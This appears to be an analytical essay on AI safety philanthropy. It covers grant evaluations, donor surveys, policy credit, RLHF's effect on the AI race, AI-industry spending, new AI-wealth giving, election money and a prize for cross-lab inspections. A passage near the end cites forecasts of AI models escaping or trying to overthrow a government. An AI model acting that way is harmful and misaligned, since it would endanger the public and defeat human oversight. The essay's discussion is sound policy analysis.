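One of the two evaluations Sempere published covered a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, assuming a similar grant every year, and rated the grant more successful than expected. But views matter only if some viewers become researchers or donors, or if the videos change wider opinion, and he couldn't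 measure those effects. The other evaluation covered a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. According to its organiser, the grant kept the centre open until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs.

Sempere also noticed that people did better if they had already done the kind of work they wanted money for. But these people are also the most likely to carry on without a grant. Miles, for example, was already getting about $12,000 a year from supporters. A fund that backs only proven people could therefore have an excellent success rate while changing very little.

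A funder can avoid guessing at future results by paying for finished work. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. By the end of September 2026 it had paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work, according to Manifund. Its judges still have to decide what the work is worth, but they can read it first. Prizes are less useful to researchers who can't afford to work unpaid.

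Most reviews of later grants are less informative than Sempere's. Longview Philanthropy publishes an annual report on its small public fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. The report's summary describes what the grantees were trying to do but not what effect their work had. Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets it support confidential projects but prevents outsiders from checking them.

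### Asking people what drew them in

In late 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of them picked by its staff and advisers as likely to have especially valuable careers. Many worked on AI safety or on other efforts to protect the long-term future. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports what they thought had most increased the good they could expect to do. By one measure, organisations got about 40 percent of the credit, conversations with particular people about 30 percent, books and articles about 15 percent, and local groups and online forums about 10 percent.

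Before the survey, Open Philanthropy's staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest. The answers suggested much smaller differences. This result is harder to dismiss as the funder's wishful thinking because it went against what the staff expected.

The survey results also support the case for student groups. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 percent of the credit respondents gave to groups of any kind. Respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20 on average, and thought 16 would have been better for them. Atlas came last in CAIS's model, largely because it cost so much per student, although respondents' preference for hearing these ideas earlier might seem to favour programmes like it.

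Rose warns that the survey mainly collected success stories. It could not include people who left because the movement put them off, or students who never came to a meeting. Respondents were also guessing what they would have done otherwise. OpenAI ranked in the second tier of influences, which shows that an organisation can get credit for a person's career even if some donors think it has made the world more dangerous.

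### What funders say they got wrong

Funders have admitted mistakes in how they treat applicants, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's confusing use of its advisory panel. They are less specific about grants that failed or did harm.

Open Philanthropy's statements suggest that it gave money too slowly. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10 percent chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. Berger and Oehlsen now think that some of its early views, which once felt radical, were accurate or even conservative. A funder that underestimated how fast AI would advance probably gave too little at the start. At CAIS's discount rate of 20 percent a year, research done in 2026 is worth 41 percent as much as the same research in 2022. But more money in 2022 would have helped only if there had been enough good people to fund, and McAleese counted about 400 people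 in the whole field. By 2026 the shortage was partly of staff at the funder itself, where Muehlhauser complained that grants were waiting for someone to examine them.

Berger calls the 2016 forecast and the early grants "very prescient in hindsight". The forecast looks good, but a funder can be right about a danger and still pay for the wrong remedy. Open Philanthropy's grant-makers practise predicting the main results of the grants they approve, and they track how the predictions turn out. If Coefficient published the predictions and results for each grant, readers could see which results surprised it and whether its large grants did better than its small ones.

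### Laws and government institutes

Funders usually claim only part of the credit for policy. Open Philanthropy said its money had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in some of 2023's most important developments across its causes. This claim is sensibly cautious, but nobody can test it without knowing how large the role was.

Two California bills show how hard it is to measure the effect of grants more exactly. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required risk assessments. In 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. The Secure AI Project, a Survival and Flourishing Fund grantee, was an official sponsor of SB 53, so donors can trace their money to the campaign, but not to the result. Safety groups had campaigned for the vetoed bill too, and SB 53's narrower text, the senator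 who wrote both bills and Anthropic's endorsement may all have helped it become law. Donors who count SB 53 as a success should also count the earlier bill as a failure.

Events may also matter more than grants. Berger says that American politicians were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, even though Open Philanthropy was giving far more to it than in 2022. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a public concern. Donors more plausibly influenced whom the institutes could hire than whether they were created, because donors had spent years paying to train people. An institute's staff records could show how many employees had come through funded programmes, but not whether it would have found equally good people elsewhere.

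The drafts of a law would provide better evidence. If a grantee proposed a clause that nobody else had suggested, and lawmakers then adopted it, the grantee probably made a difference. Even then, the law might not make anyone safer. Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser, who wondered in 2020 whether stricter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

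### Have the grants made AI more dangerous?

Critics' best-known example of safety research that backfired is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as a way to train AI on the many human goals that are too hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used the method to turn language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions. In its 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method, came out later that year and set off a commercial race.

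Donors had ties to this work but probably paid for little of it. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy and working at OpenAI when it received its $30 million grant, but his paper came out only a few months later. The episode is better evidence that safety research can speed up AI than that the grants sped it up.

People in the field disagree about whether RLHF was a mistake. FAR.AI cites it as the kind of transformative result it hopes to repeat. Berger and Oehlsen argue that advances in safety make technology more useful and more accepted by the public, which they consider a benefit but someone who thinks society needs more time would consider harmful. Companies would probably have found a similar method eventually, since customers want products that follow instructions, so any harm depends on how much sooner they got RLHF.

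With 1,100 people working on AI safety, if research brings dangerous AI forward by a month, the field loses roughly 92 person-years of work it could have done first. To make up for that, a technique that speeds AI up by a month would have to contribute more to safety than 92 person-years of ordinary safety research. If the field keeps growing, the loss will be larger because more people will be working when the lost month comes.

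Other grants carry the same risk. A company may use a test of whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks to find where its own agents need improvement. Donors also gave money or experience to people who went on to build competing AI businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mechanize. The effect of a single company of that size, good or bad, could outweigh that of hundreds of small grants. The usual evaluations can show that a grant was wasted but not that it did harm, because the worst category in Sempere's review is "not successful" and the lowest relevance in CAIS's examples is zero.

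### Why nobody has measured the effect

Knowing what a grant caused requires knowing what would have happened without it. Researchers usually estimate this from similar people who didn't get the money. Rejected applicants are one such group, but none of these evaluations followed them. Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself, so many of its grants have no rejected applicants to follow.

Donors care most about preventing a catastrophe, but catastrophes are too rare for their absence to show that the grants work. Suppose the grants reduce the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years from 5 percent to 4 percent. That would be a huge achievement, but ten years without a catastrophe would be only slightly more likely with the grants (96 percent) than without them (95 percent).

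Most people who could do such a study depend on the donors. Rose worked for Open Philanthropy when he surveyed the people it wanted to influence, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for CAIS in 2025. These ties don't make their figures wrong, and both Rose and CAIS acknowledged serious limitations in what they published. But an evaluator who might later need a grant has little reason to look for harm, and few people outside the field know enough to do such a study.

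### A study that donors could run

A funder could learn a lot about whether its grants work by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line. If it scored everyone who applied for a grant to move into AI safety and had money for half of them, the applicants on either side of the line should be much alike, apart from the money. Three years later, the funder could check how many in each group work in the field, and ask experts to rate their research without telling them who got a grant.

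Such a study needs a fair number of people. If 60 percent of the funded group and 40 percent of the others were working in the field, 40 people in each group would be too few to rule out chance. With 100 in each, the 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the study could show that the grants probably had an effect. BlueDot made 95 career grants in the first ten months of 2026, so it could reach that number within a few years, or sooner if other funders took part. Choosing at random among borderline applicants would give stronger evidence, because it would remove even small systematic differences in promise between the groups.

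Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, which makes the grants look less effective than they are. If a grant raises someone's chance of working in the field by 20 points, but 30 of the 100 rejected applicants get a similar grant from another donor, the measured gap shrinks to 14 points. The study would also not detect cases where a grantee takes a job that someone equally good would otherwise have taken. And it could show only that grants produce more researchers or better papers, not that those make AI safer.

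Old rounds are less suitable. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) describes a round in which the managers voted independently, then settled on 21 grants through discussion. Even if records of the votes survive, 21 grants is too small a sample, and the discussion may have moved the most promising people above the funding cutoff. After a month of applications, the fund also received an unexpected donation of about $715,000 and reopened applications for two weeks, which changed who was competing. The extra grants would have shown what additional money achieves if the fund had already ranked the applicants and then funded more of them.

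The S-process doesn't allow this kind of comparison, because its grants shrink to nothing as a group approaches the line. In the earlier example with groups X and Y, the money ran out when another dollar was worth about 5.1 points. Suppose a third group's first dollar had been worth 5.2 points and its curve had fallen as slowly as Y's. It would have received only about $23,000, while a group just below the line would have received nothing. We couldn't expect a study to find a difference in results from such a small difference in money. Each recommender also has a separate line, which moves as the others give money.

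The Survival and Flourishing Fund could study its speculation grants, each of which a speculator has to approve or refuse, by sending every request to one of its 40 or so speculators at random. Some groups would get a generous speculator and others a strict one. Any later difference between these groups would come from the speculators' decisions, not from the quality of the applicants. For the study to work, the fund would have to stop refused groups from asking another speculator.

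## Can philanthropic money offset the AI race?

Even if every grant worked, donors would be trying to influence an industry that spends far more than they do. In the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres and the chips inside them. By the end of October, their plans came to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Donors expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, so the four companies are spending nearly $400 for every dollar donors give. Fitzgerald thinks the companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down.

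This comparison overstates the gap because much of the companies' spending isn't for frontier AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but only $51.1 billion of that was for its cloud business, which also runs ordinary companies' websites and databases. Google expects its servers to last six years and its data centres up to 40, so part of this year's spending pays for computing in later years. Even if only a tenth of the four companies' spending went to frontier AI, it would still be about 40 times what donors give. The total also leaves out other companies in the race. SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models, plans to invest $88.1 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, though some of that is presumably for rockets.

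The ratio also makes donors look weaker than they are, because they don't have to match the companies' spending. A law costs little to write compared with the data centres it covers. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that New York's governor signed an order in July 2026 that stopped construction of new data centres above 50 megawatts for a year. Safety donors may have had nothing to do with the order, but it shows how much construction a government can stop. Research can also have a large effect relative to its cost, because every company can copy a safety method that works.

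Comparing donors' grants with the companies' own safety spending would be fairer, but no frontier company seems to publish a total. By McAleese's count, companies and public bodies together employed about 245 safety staff in 2025. If all of them had worked for companies and each had cost $1 million a year, the companies would have spent $245 million, plus computing costs. The companies' joint fund for outside research, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, has had just over $10 million since 2023.

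### More money than people to use it

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Her estimate, in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), started from large holdings such as the OpenAI Foundation's stake, then worth about $220 billion, and the Anthropic founders' pledges. It covers all causes, not just AI safety.

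It also depends on how fast people give. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that Ransohoff assumes donors will give away about 10 percent of this capital each year. In earlier booms, the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5 percent. Vota's *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?* (2026) instead applies the 5 percent that American law requires private foundations to pay out each year. The highest range comes from *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. The last column shows what AI safety would get if it received a tenth of the money, a share used only for illustration.

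| Basis of the estimate | Annual giving to all causes | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 percent of the capital Ransohoff's figure implies | $3.7–5.6B | $0.4–0.6B |
| 5 percent payout (Vota) | $17B | $1.7B |
| Ransohoff | At least $37B | $3.7B |
| CGD | $50–100B | $5–10B |

Other causes are competing for the same money. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, to $1 billion, according to KSL. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work influenced many of these donors, called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty.

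Even at the middle estimates, AI safety would have more money than it could easily use. At $3.7 billion a year, it would have over $3 million for each of the 1,100 or so people McAleese counted. The field has grown since that count and can spend some of the money on computing, but it can't train thousands of good researchers in a year.

There aren't enough people to choose the grants either. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, through grants and investments. Most of them depend on a tiny number of advisers. Coefficient's 43 AI staff are handling about $1 billion this year, or $23 million each. At that rate, it would take about 160 people to handle $3.7 billion.

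A reader on Ransohoff's site objected that the United States already has plenty of charities able to use the money. The country has more than 1.5 million charities, and 88 percent operate on less than $500,000 a year. The reader thinks donors overlook them because they seem unimpressive. The objection is a good one if the money is for food banks or clinics, but it is weaker for AI safety, because few of those charities could test whether a model is deceiving its users.

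Coefficient says the shortage is partly a lack of new organisations. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it says that it and other funders get no promising applications for most of the work they want done. For example, nobody is doing enough to advise governments in many important but neglected countries, or to write better specifications of how models should behave.

*Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's attempt to find founders the field lacks, compares AI with other dangerous industries. Aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had nothing similar. The largest grants on offer are more than $200 million each, and ten such grants would total more than the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

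Few groups will grow that large, and it will be hard to tell which ones should. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns founders that a non-profit has no rising revenue to show that its work is succeeding, and that experts disagree about fundamental questions. Unlike a business, which needs customers, a safety group with a bad idea can keep going as long as its funder likes it.

Coefficient hopes that many founders will come from frontier AI companies. These people know how the systems work, but they are expensive to hire. Hashim noted in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Donors can match a salary, but they can't offer access to unreleased models, which also draws experts to the companies.

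Some evidence suggests that donors can start organisations quickly. Halcyon Futures, which helps people set up groups in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, reports launching 30 organisations and companies that later raised $500 million, according to Manifund. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after their first conversation. He is starting an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. But a prize-winning mathematician is unusually easy to judge as a founder, and most of Tailwind's applicants will need more checking by the same scarce staff.

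### Money that arrives late

The new donors can't give most of their money yet. Suppose Anthropic's employees donate their shares once they can, in spring 2027. If the money then goes through a donor-advised fund and takes a few months to reach a charity, it might pay for staff who start work in May 2028, 18 months after the flotation.

AI could change a great deal in that time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) says that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. If that continued for 18 months, the measures behind those figures would rise about sixfold for software development and twelvefold for cybersecurity. The new staff would be studying very different systems from the ones that worried donors when they made their pledges.

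Some people expect the danger to come even sooner. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027 (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He puts the chance of AI taking over at about 50% if people build it as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks companies should probably slow down now. If he is right about the timing, much of the Anthropic money will come too late to prepare for the first crisis.

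The OpenAI Foundation has fewer excuses for waiting, since it had already planned to invest at least $1 billion in a year. The forum post *USD1 billion is not enough OpenAI Foundation must start* argues that this is far too slow for a body with more than $150 billion. If the usual 5 percent payout rule applied, the Foundation would have to give away over $7 billion a year. But that is nearly four times the expected funding for AI safety in 2026, and the Foundation's AI resilience team is still small. It would have to either send most of the money to other causes or make very large grants after little investigation.

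Donors who already have cash can make up for part of the delay by spending it now and relying on the new donors to take over later. Coefficient seems to be doing some of this. Berger said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly because "we want to spend faster in response to these trends". This is sensible if the Anthropic money arrives, but if it doesn't, groups that hired because they expected it will have to make cuts in 2028, and Coefficient will have less left to help them.

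### Fortunes tied to the industry

Whether that money arrives depends on share prices. In autumn 2026, investors grew worried about how much the largest technology companies were spending on AI. The companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their quarterly results, and Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent, according to Finance.ua. A similar fall in Anthropic's shares from the flotation price would cut the founders' pledge by about $15 billion, equal to about eight years of AI safety funding at the 2026 level.

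A donor who holds the shares as a mission hedge might accept this, but in a crash, data centres might keep opening for some time after the grants had stopped. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for computing equipment, energy and other supplies. It can't cancel those just because its share price falls, whereas a donor who has only promised to give can wait for the price to recover before giving.

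A longer slump could slow the race too, whatever safety donors do, because companies that depend on outside money have to slow down if investors stop supplying it. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in during the third quarter. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities to help pay for construction, and Meta planned to issue $95 billion. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #192*, Anthropic has also arranged a $63 billion debt deal to pay for Google's AI chips.

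Donors whose wealth is in AI shares lose money when they succeed in restraining the industry. If a strict law on frontier models cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, the founders' pledge would fall by about $22 billion, roughly 12 times the funding expected for the whole field this year. Someone who cares only about preventing a catastrophe should still want the law if it works, but a donor who isn't sure it would work has a strong financial reason to prefer research.

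### Elections

Donors can't use most of this money in elections, because the ban on campaigning by charities covers Good Ventures and any charity that receives the Anthropic founders' shares. A public charity can spend a limited part of its budget on lobbying for a bill, but a private foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying. Tallinn probably can't donate even his own money to American campaigns, since federal law bars donations from foreigners who aren't permanent residents.

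An American donor can give without limit to a "super PAC", a committee that may spend any amount on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. But the donor has to use taxed money, which makes these gifts expensive for Anthropic's longer-serving employees. Suppose one of them has $1 million of shares that originally cost almost nothing. If she gives them to charity under the company's matching scheme, charity gets $4 million. If she sells them and pays 35 percent in tax, she has $650,000 for a super PAC. She should choose the super PAC only if a dollar there would do at least about six times as much good as a dollar given to charity.

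The industry's political donors have no such reason to hold back. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It opposes candidates who, in its view, want to regulate AI too much. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In July, Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC on the same side. These sums don't include everything the two sides raised for the November elections, so the final gap may be quite different.

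On these figures, the industry's side has about six times as much political money as the safety side, whereas the gap was nearly 400 times in the comparison with capital spending. An extra $20 million would therefore make far more difference in an election than in building data centres. But the best-known gift on the safety side came from Anthropic, a frontier AI company that can support the rules that suit it and withdraw its support from those it doesn't like. Donors who want stricter rules than Anthropic does would need political money of their own.

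Money can't settle everything in politics either. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make frontier companies hire licensed auditors and authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's AI standards centre. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the best and most serious AI safety bill so far. But the bill would also have blocked some state laws for three years, and safety advocates disagreed about whether that was worth it. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the elections, and a few million dollars more for advocacy would hardly have changed that. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

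### A prize for inspections

Tallinn is also trying to get AI companies to accept inspections without buying their shares, through the prize for inspections in which one frontier company helps to examine another. He has promised $5 million plus $1 for every $2 that other funders add, up to a total prize of $20 million. The prize would be $11 million if they gave $4 million, and would reach its limit if they gave $10 million.

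Each inspection needs three organisations, according to 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*. An independent supervisor, which must be a non-governmental body with expertise in auditing AI, starts the inspection and is mainly responsible for it. It hires a frontier company as a contractor to supply experts, computing power and AI tools. A second frontier company agrees to let the supervisor and contractor look for dangers in its unreleased systems. If the two companies inspect each other, each direction counts as a separate inspection and needs all three roles. There is no deadline, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund will consider grants to help organisers prepare.

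The prize is far too small to persuade a frontier company to agree to an inspection. If Anthropic's managers thought an embarrassing inspection might reduce the company's value at its stock market listing by 1 percent, they would be risking $15 billion, or 750 times the largest possible prize. The money could make a difference only to a company that was already close to agreeing.

But $20 million is a lot for the supervisor. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, started with $7.5 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Miles Brundage founded it after leading policy research at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders can't yet properly check companies' safety claims. A prize of this size could fund an organisation like AVERI for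 several years. The supervisor could then offer companies more than criticism, including a plan and staff who had worked out how to protect the companies' secrets.

Those secrets are probably the hardest part, because no company wants a competitor's engineers near an unreleased model. Technical methods can let an auditor test a model without seeing how it works inside. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in which the security measures added less than 5 percent to the computing needed. Most of the cost was in legal agreements and in people reviewing code, which a prize could pay for. But the test ran on a single chip, and an auditor would have had to rely on Google's own services to confirm that everything had run as promised.

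Industries have set up their own inspections before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the first TÜV, one of the German safety inspectorates that now also test cars, to this association. The entrepreneurs had a direct financial reason to support inspections, because they shared the cost of explosions through the insurance. They were also protecting equipment they used, whereas an AI company would be opening its most valuable product to a rival.

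AI companies could have similar reasons to accept inspections. The Decoder suggests that business customers and insurers might demand audits even if governments don't. One company's escaped model could also harm a competitor or provoke a law that hurts the whole industry. The prize seems most useful for arranging the first inspection after an accident has made companies willing. It also has a clear test of success, unlike the $60 million Tallinn put into Anthropic, and he can keep the prize money if no inspection takes place.

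### Preparing for the moment governments act

Optimists argue that donors don't need to outspend the industry, because governments can restrain it once they decide to, and that philanthropy's job is to have good laws, tests and trained people ready by then. Fist and colleagues, who worked on their proposals with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, aren't sure that slowing AI research would do more good than harm. But they think a careful slowdown will be impossible if nobody prepares for it. Their 23 recommendations include better information for governments about how companies use AI to improve AI, and ways for countries that distrust each other to check whether each is keeping an agreement.

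Events in June 2026 gave this argument some support. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, with up to 30 days of access before release. Later that month, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim wrote that officials were scrambling to act "without any defined standards or benchmarks" for deciding whether a model was safe. They could delay one of the world's most advanced models, but they were still building the tests they needed to use that power well.

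Very small grants can help with that. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, cites a $63,000 grant for a standard way of recording AI test results, which CAISI adopted. Without a common format, officials would struggle to compare different companies' models. The grant equals less than three seconds of the four largest companies' capital spending in 2026. Someone else might eventually have produced a standard without it, but $63,000 is a small enough sum for a donor to take that risk.

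New laws will also need competent auditors. Illinois has passed SB 315, which AVERI supported. From 2028, it requires audits that check whether frontier companies follow their own safety policies. If the inspection prize succeeds before then, at least one organisation will have practised inspecting a real company, and legislators will have a better idea of what to require.

Better preparation can speed up AI releases. GPT-5.6 was reportedly delayed partly so that the government could finish its testing system. If donors had helped finish that system earlier, OpenAI might have released the model sooner. People who want governments to let safe models through would welcome that, but people who think companies should stop building stronger models would not.

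Tallinn belongs to the second group. In a BBC interview after Anthropic's flotation, reported in Mediafax's *Dezvoltarea inteligenței artificiale, un risc pentru supraviețuirea omenirii. Apelul unui investitor Anthropic*, he called for a moratorium on training new models while people keep using existing ones. He said he didn't think any government had yet realised what was coming. A moratorium would need some of the same preparation as a careful slowdown, because a country that stops training will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. Many of the tools for checking that don't exist yet. *AI safety prizes* considers verifying computing power one of the best subjects for a large prize, because success is easier to define in advance there than in alignment research.
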